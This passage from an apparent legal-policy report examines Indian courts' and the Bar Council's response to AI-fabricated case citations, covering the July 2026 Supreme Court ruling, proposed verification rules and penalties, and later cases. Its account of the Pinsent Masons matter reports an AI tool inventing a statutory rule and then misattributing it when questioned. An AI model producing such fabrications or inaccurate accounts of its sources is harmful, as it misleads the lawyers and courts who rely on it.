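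Verification must therefore include finding the quoted words. TaxGuru's *SC Sets Aside Orders Based on AI-Generated Fake Citations*, by the accountant Kartik Sharma, gives the same advice. A committee might reasonably be more lenient if the advocate copied the passage from a respected textbook.

Suppose instead that an AI system summarises a real judgment wrongly and the advocate repeats the summary, with correct references and no false quotations. The summary could be called hallucinated material, but the precedent is genuine, and *In re 'P'* protects advocates who make errors of judgment. This should be misconduct only if the advocate never read the judgment and the summary contradicts something it plainly decided. Any wider rule would expose advocates to discipline for weak arguments, and their opponents would be quick to complain.

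The last example is a compilation (a bundle of judgments handed to the court) that a client or junior prepared. In October 2026, the Supreme Court dealt with one that allegedly contained fake AI-generated judgments. The Court called this an "undesirable incident", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026). Thyagarajan reported in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the judges criticised the advocate-on-record for trying to shift responsibility to the clients while "feigning ignorance" of the compilation's contents.

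That is consistent with the July ruling, which makes no exception for citations that someone else found. An advocate in this position would probably rely on *Kumaravelu*, but the comparison is weak. Kumaravelu's staff never showed him the papers, whereas an advocate who hands up a compilation has it in hand and is asking the court to use it. Good faith could still affect the penalty, for example if a trusted junior had falsely said every case was checked. The junior, if enrolled, could face a separate complaint.

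The Court's statement on misconduct concerns court precedents, so it does not literally cover an invented section of a statute, which was the error in the Pinsent Masons footnote. Sharma warns chartered accountants that a fabricated citation could now support a misconduct finding against them, but the Court mentioned only advocates, and accountants answer to a different regulator. The general law on negligence and dishonesty still applies in both situations.

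### What the direction leaves out

The direction in paragraph 9 has no deadline and does not require a report to the Court. Paragraph 21 disposes of the appeal, so the Court has no further hearing in the case at which to ask about progress.

The same judges did much more to secure compliance in *Ajay Vijh*. They ordered an audit of the disciplinary system and wanted it to involve litigants' representatives and experts in data analysis and public administration. For that audit, they told the Bar Council to consider a committee's report and file an affidavit on the action taken or proposed. They had decided Vijh's own dispute but kept the appeal listed for 31 August 2026 to consider continuing legal education and a national academy for lawyers, and they invited an affidavit from the council a week before that date.

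The judges did not explain why the AI direction got no such timetable. They may have left it out because the Vijayawada property case was still pending before them, with the Bar Council already on notice, and they could return to the subject there. Even so, they could easily have added a date to paragraph 9.

The council might also have questioned the direction itself, but the objection is much weaker here than in the 1998 case on suspending advocates. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in that case, counsel for the bar bodies argued that the Court's power to do "complete justice" reaches only the matter pending before it, which did not include professional misconduct. Misconduct by advocates was not part of the insolvency appeal either, but the July direction punishes nobody and leaves the council to use its own statutory powers.

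### If the Bar Council did nothing

The simplest remedy would be to raise the matter in the property case. One of the parties, or Shyam Divan, whom the Court appointed to assist it there, could ask the bench to require a report by a fixed date. Someone could also apply to the Court in the insolvency case, but neither Essel nor the bank has much reason to spend money litigating the conduct of the Bar in general.

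Contempt proceedings against the council would be difficult because civil contempt requires wilful disobedience, and without a deadline the council could say for a long time that it was still deliberating. An outright refusal or several ignored reminders would make a stronger case.

A High Court could also order the Bar Council to form the committee and decide by a certain date, though it would probably not dictate the guideline. Article 226 of the Constitution lets a High Court order a public body to perform a duty, and in *Ajay Vijh* the Supreme Court reaffirmed that this power extends to anyone performing public functions. The Bar Council plainly qualifies, as a statutory body under a direct order. The petitioner would have to show a sufficient interest, which an advocate facing charges could do fairly easily if no standard had been published.

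A disciplinary case does not have to wait for the national guideline, because an advocate cannot use the guideline's delay as a defence to a complaint under section 35.

### Should an "iota" of false material void a decision?

The rule on tainted decisions is more likely to be binding than the sentence on advocates, because the judges used it to decide the appeal. It is less clear how much of the rule they needed. The NCLT had cited a false authority for each of six findings, so a narrower rule against decisions that substantially depend on fake precedents would have been enough to set its order aside. The NCLAT had a sound independent basis in the guarantee and merely repeated the list. Its judgment may have been set aside under the "iota" rule, or simply because the order it had upheld no longer stood. A court could use that uncertainty to narrow the rule.

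Under the July ruling, such an order is "no decision in the eyes of the law", but it must also "be set aside", which only a court can do. Until then, the parties should obey it. If the order were a complete nullity, a losing party could ignore it, or attack it years later when the winner tried to enforce it.

The main objection to the rule is that it harms innocent parties. The bank had cited nothing false, but it lost an order that it won again in August 2026 on the text of the guarantee. The rule also gives every losing party a reason to search a judgment for one bad citation, even a marginal one. It has no exception for a party whose own advocate supplied the false case, so a litigant could in theory lose and then use that advocate's misconduct to get a second hearing.

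In a June 2026 case before the Jammu and Kashmir High Court, a school had repeatedly resisted an interim order to pay a salary. The High Court checked the authorities in the trial court's order and found that two of the main ones had incorrect citations and that one of those judgments could not be traced, according to The Law Advice's *J&K High Court Warns Judges Against Using AI-Generated Legal Material Without Verification*. It told judges to verify AI-generated citations but still rejected the challenge. LiveLaw reported that the court found the challenge to be an abuse of process. Court Book reported Justice Nargal's remark that parties must obey judicial orders until a competent court stays or changes them.

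If the missing judgment was a hallucination, the July rule would apparently have required the High Court to set the order aside. The employee would then have waited longer for the money, to the school's benefit, which is a poor result for a rule meant to protect the integrity of justice.

The Court says that fake material "would violate the sanctity of adjudication" however little of it gets in. This strict rule has a good practical basis, because nobody can reliably measure how much a false precedent influenced a judge, and the judge may not know either. If an appeal court asks only whether the result was right, it ends up writing the reasons that the parties should have received the first time. The rule also gives judges and tribunals a strong incentive to check citations, which takes little effort.

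That incentive works imperfectly, though, because the judge who fails to check is not the one harmed by a rehearing. A better rule would set the decision aside unless the party defending it shows that the false citation plainly could not have mattered. Appeal courts could also reduce the harm without changing the rule. When the facts are clear and the law is settled, they can set the order aside and decide the question themselves instead of sending it back.

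### Judges, and the change since February

In July, the bench described judges' reliance on fake precedents as "a serious lapse", replacing the word "misconduct" it had used in February. It introduced the new phrase with "Equally", so it may have considered such a lapse just as bad as misconduct by an advocate, but the legal consequences differ. Misconduct exposes an advocate to suspension or removal under section 35, while the term "serious lapse" has no such procedure attached to it.

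The softer word makes some sense, because a judge whom an advocate has misled should not automatically face a misconduct charge. That excuse seems to have been unavailable, however, in both the property and insolvency cases. Treating the wording of February's interim order as a settled rule for disciplining judges would also be risky, particularly now that the same bench has chosen a different word.

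### The ruling in later cases

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the misconduct sentence is binding, or how it fits with *In re 'P'*. The October order on the compilation comes closest to applying that sentence, because the judges refused to let an advocate-on-record pass responsibility to the clients. No court appears to have narrowed the "iota" rule either. The NCLT had the first opportunity to discuss that rule when it reheard the bank's application in August, but did not.

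## What the Bar Council has done since July 2026, and what a guideline must settle

In July 2026, the Supreme Court ordered the Bar Council of India to form a committee on AI-fabricated citations. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the committee exists. The legal press does not appear to have reported any members, draft, guideline or rule.

The council may have done more than the press has reported. The July ruling did not require it to publish its work or report to the Court, so a committee could be meeting without an announcement. Journalists might have missed a mention of one in a council resolution, an affidavit in the Vijayawada property case or an answer in Parliament.

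Some commercial websites describe "2026 BCI AI guidelines" as if they were in force, but no official document seems to support that claim. The council's circulars carry reference numbers, so an advocate who sees such a claim can ask for the number.

### The social media circular

On 17 July, fifteen days after the ruling, the council issued circular BCI:D:4657/2026 on how advocates, law students and interns should behave online. SCC Online's *Promotional Reels, Client Testimonials, Legal Influencers* summarises it in 32 points, many of them about videos made in court buildings, clipped recordings of hearings and disguised advertising. The council had formed a sub-committee on online conduct on 8 June, and its General Council approved the circular on 11 July. The members could have discussed the AI direction then, but whether they did is not public.

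The circular forbids making or sharing AI-generated images, deepfake videos, cloned voices and similar material that falsely depicts judges, lawyers, clients or court proceedings. New applicants for enrolment must sign a separate affidavit promising not to misuse AI-generated content, according to Bar and Bench's *BCI lays down regulations on social media ethics for lawyers*. Advocates already enrolled need not sign anything, but the State Bar Councils must make them aware of the standards.

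The circular lists fabricated citations, fake judgments and manipulated court records as forms of legal misinformation. But it is about what lawyers publish online, and SCC Online's summary includes nothing about checking the authorities in a petition. The circular's scheme, which grades breaches as minor, serious or aggravated, covers a fabricated citation posted on Instagram, but an advocate who gives the same citation to a judge, where it can do far more harm, faces only the general law of misconduct.

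The council says the circular applies existing duties to social media and does not create a new ethical code. It therefore presumably did not need the Chief Justice's approval, as it would for a new conduct rule. The council could issue a guideline on citations in the same way, because the preamble to the conduct rules already covers duties that the rules do not list. A circular would be quick, but an accused advocate could argue that it cannot add to the rules it interprets.

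The circular also tells each State Bar Council to set up a Digital Ethics Committee to receive complaints, preserve evidence and examine alleged violations. These committees could take complaints about citations too, which would avoid the need to build a second system. But they could not punish anyone, because the Advocates Act gives that power to the disciplinary committees.

### Three working days

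On 24 July the Supreme Court temporarily barred people from posting recordings of court hearings without the court's permission. Four days later, the Bar Council of India (2026) wrote to every State Bar Council about the order. The state councils had to display the order and the July circular on their homepages, send both to every recognised bar association and every enrolled advocate, and report within three working days that they had done so. The letter does not mention fabricated citations.

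The comparison with the AI direction is slightly unfair, because forwarding an order is much quicker than writing a standard of conduct and a scale of penalties. The council also noted that its own circular had already dealt with recordings, so the Court's order supported something the council had chosen to do. In the AI direction, the Court asked for more than the council had considered necessary in its June reply to Parliament.

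Still, the council could have sent the July ruling to every advocate in the same way, without drafting anything. No such letter appears to be public.

Five months is not a long time to draft a guideline. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, took eight months to get from its interim report on AI in court documents, in February 2026, to its final report in October, and it published the results of its consultation in July. But English lawyers could read the proposals and respond to them during that time. Indian advocates cannot tell whether drafting has started.

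### August to December

There appears to be no public record of the Bar Council of India acting on citations in August, September or October. In November, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked CLEA, a legal education body, to develop model rules for disclosing the material use of AI, according to The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules*. "Material" would presumably exclude spell-checking, which the draft court regulations seem to cover. Because the request is about disclosure, the model rules might not cover how advocates should check citations.

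The best-documented event involving a State Bar Council was a training programme in Mumbai on 21 November. The Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa and an association of law firms held it for more than 3,000 advocates, and 325 bar associations joined by video. Justice Prasanna B. Varale of the Supreme Court told them in Marathi never to "rely blindly on chatbots" or submit misleading AI-generated filings (Joshi, *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*). He cited Stanford research on hallucinations and said that advocates in the taluka (sub-district) courts were disadvantaged by the digital divide.

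The speech reached far more practising advocates than most court orders do, though it created no rule. No State Bar Council appears to have published its own standard on citations, but a council does not need one to train its members or open a disciplinary case.

### Who should write the guideline

The July direction lets the council choose the committee's members. Bar and Bench's *What the India AI Impact Summit means for Indian legal practice* proposed an expert committee that would include technologists, data protection specialists and consumer advocates. Technologists could explain which errors a legal research tool is likely to make. An advocate from a busy district court would be at least as useful, because the committee needs to know what people can realistically check on the morning of a hearing.

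### What counts as verification

In June 2025, the English High Court said in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The court named the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers.

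An Indian guideline could similarly name the courts' own websites, the established law reports and reputable commercial databases. Describing types of source would be better than listing approved products, because a list would quickly go out of date and would favour publishers that charge for access. Advocates should also be free to use more than one source, because databases contain mistakes. Indian Kanoon, for example, lists the Andhra Pradesh High Court's order in the property case under the wrong title.

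The guideline should state that asking a chatbot whether a case is real does not count as verifying it. The Pinsent Masons case, which the Supreme Court described in a footnote to its July ruling, shows why. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) set out what happened from the firm's messages and 59 pages of AI chat, though he made no final findings of fact.

The firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else. The court asked what power it had to release the outgoing practitioner from liability as a liquidator. A junior solicitor replied with the text of a rule that an AI program had invented. The program's output had included a warning that the wording might be a paraphrase and a recommendation to take a few minutes to check the official legislation website. The junior sent the letter nine minutes later, apparently having only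 removed the quotation marks.

When the court asked where the words came from, the junior went back to the program. It attributed them to a different paragraph of the same rule, but they were not there either. The junior had to paste in the whole rule before the program's output stated that the wording did not exist.

Judge Mullen had found the error by looking up the rule on the official website and in a textbook, reading the neighbouring rules, and searching for some of the phrases. When a judgment's text is searchable, a reader can check a quotation in seconds by searching for a distinctive phrase. According to an article on Law and Other Things, an invented passage in a real judgment is nearly impossible to detect without reading the whole judgment. That is too pessimistic for searchable judgments but fair for older ones that exist only as scanned pages.

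A sensible minimum would require advocates to open each cited judgment in an authoritative source, confirm the parties, court and date, and find any quoted words. This should apply to every authority, whether it came from a chatbot, a website or a colleague's old petition. Advocates should also read enough of the judgment to know that it supports their point, but disciplinary committees should rarely punish an honest mistake about whether it does.

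A stricter option is to keep AI away from case law altogether, as Garfield, the English AI-driven law firm, does. A regulator can examine one firm's system before the firm opens, but the Bar Council cannot do that for the tools that almost two million advocates choose. A ban would also prevent the legitimate practice of finding a real case through a chatbot and then reading it. Judge Mullen accepted that AI can provide a starting point for research.

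The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, deal with verification and disclosure in separate guidelines. India could do the same, so that the argument over disclosing AI use does not delay a rule on checking citations. The New York document is 96 pages, but a duty that every advocate in India must follow before filing anything should fit on one page.

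### A certificate with each filing

The council could require advocates to certify that they have checked every authority in a filing. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association has suggested this for petitions seeking permission to appeal.

The best argument for a certificate comes from the older law on misconduct. Under *In re 'P'*, ordinary negligence is not misconduct, so an advocate who failed to check a citation can argue that the failure was only careless. An advocate who signed a certificate without checking has also made a false statement to the court, which a disciplinary committee would find much easier to treat as a moral failing.

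In England, the Civil Justice Council asked in its *Interim Report and Consultation* (2026) whether lawyers' use of AI in court documents needed new rules. The final report recommended against a general declaration of AI use for statements of case or skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's argument). It kept the February consultation's proposal that these documents need only name the lawyer taking professional responsibility, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). It also rejected a general duty to identify the AI tool, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, and a requirement to get permission before using one, according to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026).

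The Civil Justice Council did want declarations about evidence. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test their reports. The distinction is sound because anyone can look up a judgment, whereas there is no similar way to check whether a witness's words are the witness's own.

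That reasoning is a stronger argument against declaring AI use than against certifying that someone has checked the citations. The main problem with a certificate is that it can become a formality. An advocate who files several petitions a day will soon end each one with the same paragraph, and a clerk may add it before anyone has finished the research.

A list would be harder to fill in automatically. For each authority, it could state where the advocate read the judgment, the page or paragraph relied on, and who checked it. Preparing the list would take time, which is a serious drawback in an urgent application about someone's liberty, so the guideline could let advocates complete it a day or two after filing.

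The Bar Council can tell advocates to prepare such a list, but a court would have to change its own rules before its registry could refuse a petition filed without one. Until then, advocates could keep the list in their files and produce it if a judge or disciplinary committee asked. The list would protect careful advocates, who could use it to prove what they had checked and when.

### Junior, senior and advocate-on-record

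English judges have held all the lawyers involved responsible for fake citations. At an earlier stage of the Haringey case, Mr Justice Ritchie referred a barrister and a team of solicitors to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs after their court documents cited five fake cases, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*. The June 2025 judgment added that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research must also check it, just as they would be responsible for relying on a trainee's work.

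The two solicitors supervising the junior at Pinsent Masons did not know the junior had used AI. Judge Mullen accepted that they had not meant to mislead the court, but noted that either would have discovered the problem by checking the quoted rule. They remained accountable for the junior's work.

In a Supreme Court case in India, a junior may find the authorities, an advocate-on-record files them and a senior advocate argues from them. If the guideline made only the advocate-on-record responsible, everyone would know whom to blame, but the senior could read out a fabricated case without consequence and the junior would have little reason to admit where the case came from. If all three had to check everything, the client would pay for the same work three times, or each lawyer would assume that another had done it.

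It would be better to divide the duty. The advocate who files the document should make sure that someone has checked every authority in it. The senior should check the cases they rely on in argument. The junior should tell the others whether AI produced any of the research and whether anyone has checked it. Judge Mullen thought the supervisors should have made this expectation clear to their junior. Disclosure within a legal team also avoids most objections to disclosing AI use to the court, because the judge and the opponent never see it.

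This division could still be hard on juniors, who are easy to blame and may have had one night to draft the petition. A disciplinary committee should ask who set the deadline and whether the senior made it possible for the junior to check the citations.

An advocate may also receive a bundle of judgments from a client company's legal department. The Bar Council's 2026 draft Advocates Act excludes in-house lawyers at private companies from its definition of "legal practitioner", according to Thyagarajan's *General Counsel not included under ‘legal practitioner’ definition*. A guideline is therefore unlikely to apply to them, so the advocate who files the bundle would have to check it.

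The English court also told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, as New Law Journal (2025) reported. In future cases it will ask whether they have done so. This suits large firms better than India's many advocates who work alone or with one or two juniors. Such measures can fail in large firms too. At Pinsent Masons, nobody followed a written policy that warned about hallucinations and required an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted work.

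### Graded penalties

The social media circular divides breaches into minor, serious and aggravated, and the council could adapt those grades for citations. One unchecked citation, promptly admitted, might normally lead to a reprimand. Several fabricated citations, or another one after a warning, might lead to a short suspension. Only advocates who deliberately invent a case or lie about where it came from would face long suspension or removal from the roll.

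*Ayinde* lists useful factors for deciding between these, including how the false material reached the court, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, how much time and money others lost, and how the material affected the case.

The lawyer's explanation deserves particular weight. In the Haringey case, the lawyers played down the fake cases as minor or cosmetic errors, which Mr Justice Ritchie considered unreasonable. Pinsent Masons' second letter presented the invented rule as a summary of several real ones. Judge Mullen wrote that if the firm had told the truth and apologised at that point, he might have taken no further action beyond making sure the firm covered its clients' costs.

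Lighter penalties for advocates who admit errors encourage them to correct the record quickly, which matters most when a judge is about to rely on a false case. But lighter penalties could also make apologies a formality. In May 2026 the Supreme Court judges hearing the property case complained about parties who use AI-generated material and apologise later. To address this, the guideline could reduce the penalty most for advocates who report the error before anyone else finds it, and little or not at all for repeat offenders.

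Some senior advocates want a fixed minimum ban. It would be simple and would probably deter people, but section 35 leaves the choice of penalty to the disciplinary committee. A circular that took away that choice would invite a legal challenge. Recommended starting points for penalties, with a duty to give reasons for departing from them, would make the state councils more consistent without that risk.

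Penalties will have little effect unless someone starts disciplinary proceedings. English judges now consider a public rebuke alone insufficient in all but exceptional cases, and they commonly refer the lawyer to the regulator. The Bar Council of India cannot tell Indian judges to make referrals, but it could tell the State Bar Councils, which can act without a complaint, to open a file whenever a court finds that an advocate cited a non-existent judgment. The State Bar Councils should not open a file merely because an order records an opponent's allegation, as the Delhi High Court's order in the Greenopolis case did.

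The English approach has not stopped the problem. The Pinsent Masons letters came about ten months after *Ayinde*, from solicitors who had every reason to know about it. Clear duties and prompt referrals make it easier to deal with offenders, but a busy junior may still trust what an AI tool produces.

### Checking in the district courts

District courts give the final decision in more than 85 per cent of litigation in India, according to Law and Other Things, which calls them "structurally blind" to fabricated citations. Unlike the draft court regulations, a conduct rule would at least apply in those courts from the start.

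However, a rule does not help a judge notice a breach. Opposing lawyers have exposed many of the known false authorities, but some hearings have no opposing lawyer. Judge Mullen considered his court particularly vulnerable because nobody contests the kind of application that Pinsent Masons had made. He caught the invented rule because he knew that part of insolvency law well. A district judge who hears land, family and criminal cases in one day is less likely to know the relevant law that well, and may have to decide an urgent request before the other side appears.

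Dhankar's proposal for compulsory checks before filing would address this, but court staff already have too much work, and an automated tool would sometimes reject citations of real cases because of a typing error or a gap in its database. A registry that used such a tool should have a person check doubtful citations and let the filing proceed in the meantime.

An easier option is to require advocates to attach the first page of each judgment and every page they quote, or a link to the judgment on a court's website. The judge could then check the quotation against the source in a minute or two. The copy would have to come from a law report or a court, because a chatbot can fabricate an entire judgment as easily as a citation.

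Printing costs money, and many advocates in small towns have no subscription to a legal database. A bar association could help by providing a shared computer and someone who knows how to search the free sources. The Mumbai event shows that a State Bar Council can reach hundreds of these associations in a day, so a council could also teach the method when it repeats the warning.

None of this would bind people who appear without a lawyer. In India, guidance for them falls to the courts. The Civil Justice Council's terms of reference did not cover them, but so many people raised the subject in the consultation that the Council recommended urgent work on guidance.

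## Action against advocates since July 2026

Until the Bar Council of India publishes a guideline, any penalty for a fabricated citation has to come from a judge, or from a State Bar Council applying the older law on misconduct. In October 2026 the Supreme Court criticised an advocate-on-record over false authorities in a filing and almost ordered his clients to pay exemplary (punitive) costs. In November the press reported that the Madhya Pradesh High Court had rebuked the state government for citing a Supreme Court decision that does not exist. Press accounts of the two cases mention no referral to a bar council. There are probably other cases, particularly in courts that reporters rarely visit.

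### The hotel dispute

*Deepak Raheja v. Omkara* concerned the companies that run two luxury hotels, the JW Marriott in Bengaluru and the Crowne Plaza in Pune. Both companies had defaulted on loans from Piramal Finance, which transferred the loans to Omkara Assets Reconstruction in December 2022. Two months later Omkara demanded repayment of everything lent to the Bengaluru company, GSTAAD Hotels, a total it put at Rs 666.5 crore, according to the NCLAT's judgment on Indian Kanoon. Omkara then took both companies into insolvency. Raheja, a promoter of GSTAAD Hotels, fought the case up to the Supreme Court.

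In late November 2025, Omkara's senior counsel, Neeraj Kishan Kaul, alleged that Raheja's rejoinder, a written answer to the other side's case, cited more than 100 fabricated or AI-generated authorities, according to The Law Reporters' *India SC to Probe claim of AI-created Citations in Major Insolvency Dispute* (2025). The judges directed their warning at Raheja rather than his lawyers, saying they would take him to task if the allegation proved true, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court to examine claim that imaginary AI-generated case laws were cited*.

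At a hearing in early December before Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine George Masih, Raheja's senior counsel, C.A. Sundaram, called the incident a terrible error and said, "I have never been more embarrassed." The fullest account is caalley's *Fake cases, twisted verdicts as petitioner files 'AI reply'* (2025), a reprint of a Times of India report, which puts the number of fake cases in the hundreds and describes the incident as the first misuse of AI detected in the Supreme Court. Kaul also said that some of the cases were real but that the rejoinder misreported what they had decided. If he was right, a search for the case names alone would not have revealed those errors.

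Sundaram read out an affidavit from the advocate-on-record, who apologised unconditionally, promised to be more careful and asked to withdraw the rejoinder. The judges said they could not "simply brush it aside". They also asked why the advocate-on-record should take the blame, since the document stated that it had been drafted under the litigant's guidance.

That statement is weak evidence that Raheja did the research. Indian affidavits often include a standard line that counsel drafted the document on the client's instructions, and advocates tend to copy it from one filing to the next. Nobody appears to have established publicly who used an AI tool, or which one.

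Kaul sought a much heavier sanction than costs. He argued that a party who had invented case law was not entitled to a hearing, and that judges with 70 to 80 cases to hear could not be expected to spot the falsehoods themselves. The judges heard Raheja's appeal anyway, without ruling on the objection. This was probably the right choice, because if they had refused to hear him, he could have lost the companies over research that his lawyers had a duty to check.

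### The October judgment

The Court dismissed the appeals on 15 October 2026. Thyagarajan reports that it upheld both insolvencies and held that the NCLT does not need to work out the exact debt before admitting an application. The judges then turned to the false authorities and described a compilation of judgments, to which Omkara's side had objected at once. When they questioned the advocate-on-record about it, he said the appellants were entirely responsible. Senior counsel later accepted responsibility and asked for forgiveness on the appellants' behalf.

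This is hard to reconcile with the December hearing, where the advocate-on-record himself apologised and the judges wondered why he should. He may have blamed his clients when the objection was first raised, then apologised after taking advice. The compilation and the rejoinder may also have been separate documents with different excuses. Thyagarajan's account of the judgment includes the attempt to blame the clients but not the affidavit of apology.

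If the compilation was a separate document, the claim of ignorance is especially hard to believe. A compilation normally contains copies of the judgments counsel will rely on. Whoever prepared this one should have discovered that there was nothing to copy, unless it held only summaries or an AI system had also written the judgments. Comparing one or two entries with a law report would have been enough to raise suspicion.

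The judges first ordered the appellants to pay exemplary costs, but Thyagarajan does not give the amount. After learning that Raheja had died, they replaced the order with "no order as to costs".

Raheja's death is a good reason not to charge his estate, but it does not explain why nobody else paid. The insolvency regulator's list of orders, *Supreme Court*, shows that he had a co-appellant. The advocate-on-record had filed the material, and the judges thought he had been less than candid about it. They could have considered making him pay personally, referring him to his State Bar Council, or suspending his status as an advocate-on-record, as the Court did to another advocate for a month in 2017. Thyagarajan reports none of these steps, and his account of the judgment does not mention the July ruling. Any of these steps would have required the judges to hear the advocate's defence, which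 may be why they only criticised him when the case was otherwise finished.

The judgment also did not identify the fabricated decisions or find that AI had generated any of them. The judges recorded Omkara's allegation that the compilation was "replete" with non-existent judgments, but did not make that finding themselves. A State Bar Council that wanted to take up the matter would therefore have to obtain the compilation and check the citations. Checking a hundred citations at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, but one proven fabrication would be enough for a charge. The committee could also use the affidavit of apology, which is close to an admission that the authorities were false, though not necessarily that the advocate knew they were.

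His one new argument would be that he filed the material in 2025, before the Supreme Court declared that citing unverified AI-generated judgments is misconduct. This should not help him much, because *In re 'P'* made gross negligence punishable in 1963, and citing more than 100 unchecked authorities in one filing is an extreme case of it.

### The dismissed police officer

In 2024, the state of Madhya Pradesh dismissed Piyush Mani Tiwari, an acting sub-inspector at the police headquarters in Bhopal, after a cleaner made an accusation against him. He challenged the dismissal in the High Court. The State replied that a court reviewing such a decision may not reassess the evidence, and relied heavily on a Supreme Court judgment it cited as *State of Andhra Pradesh vs. S.S. Mohammad Nisar*, (2008) 5 SCC 230.

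Justice Vivek Kumar Singh found no such judgment in the law reports. The reference belongs to a decision on suspending a sentence in the criminal appeal of Sidhartha Vashisht, also known as Manu Sharma, according to Bar and Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law*. The judge thought it "glaringly apparent" that the State's lawyers had used an AI tool, which had joined an invented name to a real but unrelated reference. The inference is reasonable because a typing error can produce a wrong page number but not a whole case. The report does not mention any admission or explanation from the State.

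The invented case was also unnecessary, because Indian courts have long held that a High Court reviewing a dismissal does not normally rehear the evidence, and a lawyer could have found a genuine authority in a few minutes in a law library. The invented judgments in the Vijayawada property case also supported elementary law. Lawyers may be most tempted to skip the check on points they already know to be right. But if the judge had accepted the point because of the false case, he might have declined to look closely at the evidence on which Tiwari was dismissed.

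Justice Singh called the drafting "callous and irresponsible" and cautioned the State against "reckless practices". He described checking citations as a "basic professional duty" and said that failing to check them bordered on actively misleading the court. These words come close to the test of gross negligence in *In re 'P'*. However, in the passages Bar and Bench quotes, he did not call the conduct misconduct, although the Supreme Court had done so four months earlier.

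The judge sent copies of the judgment to the state's Law Secretary and the Advocate General. He expected the Advocate General's office to ensure that drafting counsel verify every citation before anyone swears to the document. *MP High Court Pulls Up State For Citing Fake, AI-Generated Judgment* (Pahwa, 2026) also includes that expectation in its headline. Bar and Bench did not report any costs order or referral by the court.

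Sending the judgment to the Advocate General has some practical value, because the Advocate General runs the government's legal work and can change how it is done. The office could require a second lawyer to check citations, or stop giving cases to the advocate who drafted the reply. Losing government work might well hurt that advocate more than a reprimand.

But it is a poor substitute for a referral. The Advocate General has a formal role in the state's disciplinary cases and is the official best placed to press for discipline, but has an obvious reason to prefer a quiet internal solution because the Advocate General's own office is responsible for the filing. The State Bar Council does not need the Advocate General's help, since Justice Singh's judgment is public, identifies the false case and shows where the reference leads. The council would mainly need to find out who drafted the reply.

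### Warnings, referrals and completed penalties

Only a reprimand, suspension or removal from the roll is a completed penalty. A judge's warning that citing fabricated cases may lead to discipline does not start a case, and a bar council that receives a referral may still decline to proceed or clear the advocate. Headlines about courts "cracking down" can make it sound as if advocates are losing their licences when courts have only issued warnings or referrals.

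Both courts only voiced criticism, apart from the costs order that the Supreme Court withdrew. A disciplinary case could still have begun without being mentioned in a court order. Omkara, for example, could have complained about the advocate-on-record at any time since November 2025.

It is therefore unknown how many State Bar Councils have issued notices over AI citations since July, or whether any has reprimanded or suspended an advocate. No official body appears to publish a national count of disciplinary cases. Even that count would not show how many involved AI citations, because councils could record a fabricated citation as negligence, misleading the court or "other misconduct". The performance audit that the Supreme Court ordered in July could provide this information if the auditors asked each council to count these complaints separately.

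A suspension is more likely to become known than a reprimand, because a suspended advocate has to stop appearing in court, clients need new lawyers, and judges and colleagues notice. A reprimand is recorded on the roll, which few people have reason to check. The lack of press reports is therefore some evidence that suspensions are rare, but very weak evidence about reprimands and no evidence about complaints still waiting for a hearing.

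A State Bar Council that received a complaint on the day of the Raheja judgment would have until October 2027 to decide it, and for a complaint about the Madhya Pradesh reply received in late November, the deadline would be late November 2027. No penalty is known five months after the July ruling, which is what one would expect even if the councils were doing their work properly.

### Has the ruling changed what courts do?

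The two later cases can be set beside the two known earlier ones in which advocates had submitted the disputed petitions.

| Case | Response from the filing side | What the court did | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenopolis, Delhi High Court, September 2025 | Withdrew the petition | Allowed the withdrawal, without costs | None |
| Petition in the Supreme Court, 13 February 2026 | Counsel said the judgments came from websites, and apologised | Accepted the apology, dismissed the petition and cautioned lawyers | None reported |
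| *Deepak Raheja*, Supreme Court, 15 October 2026 | Advocate-on-record apologised but also blamed the clients; senior counsel asked for forgiveness | Criticised the advocate-on-record; ordered exemplary costs against the clients, then dropped them | None reported |
| *Piyush Mani Tiwari*, Madhya Pradesh High Court, reported 19 November 2026 | None reported | Cautioned the State and sent the judgment to the Law Secretary and Advocate General | None reported |

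The written criticism has become harsher. The signed order in Greenopolis did not criticize the lawyers, and LiveLaw reported that in February the judges cautioned orally that AI had given lawyers and judges "an additional duty" to check what is real. The October and November judgments contain explicit rebukes that anyone can quote in a later case or complaint. But no advocate in the table is known to have paid anything or gone before a bar council because of a court's order, either before or after July.

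Even the harsher tone may have little to do with the ruling. The judges in *Deepak Raheja* had threatened consequences in November 2025, more than seven months before it. The February petition involved a handful of authorities, while the rejoinder allegedly involved more than 100, and judges would probably have reacted more strongly to the larger number even without the ruling. Press accounts of both later cases do not report that the judges relied on the July ruling.

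The ruling directed only the Bar Council of India to act on advocates and did not instruct trial judges or High Courts to refer anyone. A judge who discovers a false citation can therefore condemn it as strongly as the Supreme Court did without referring the advocate. If the Supreme Court had required courts to send every confirmed fabrication to the relevant State Bar Council, the Madhya Pradesh case would almost certainly have led to a referral.

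These cases cannot show whether the ruling deters advocates. Raheja's lawyers filed their rejoinder in 2025. Tiwari's petition dates from 2024, and Bar and Bench does not report when the State filed its reply, so the citation in it may also predate the ruling. A test would compare advocates' filings from before and after 2 July 2026, but many of the later filings have not yet had a serious hearing. Indian litigation is slow, so judges will be finding fabricated citations in filings from 2025 for years.

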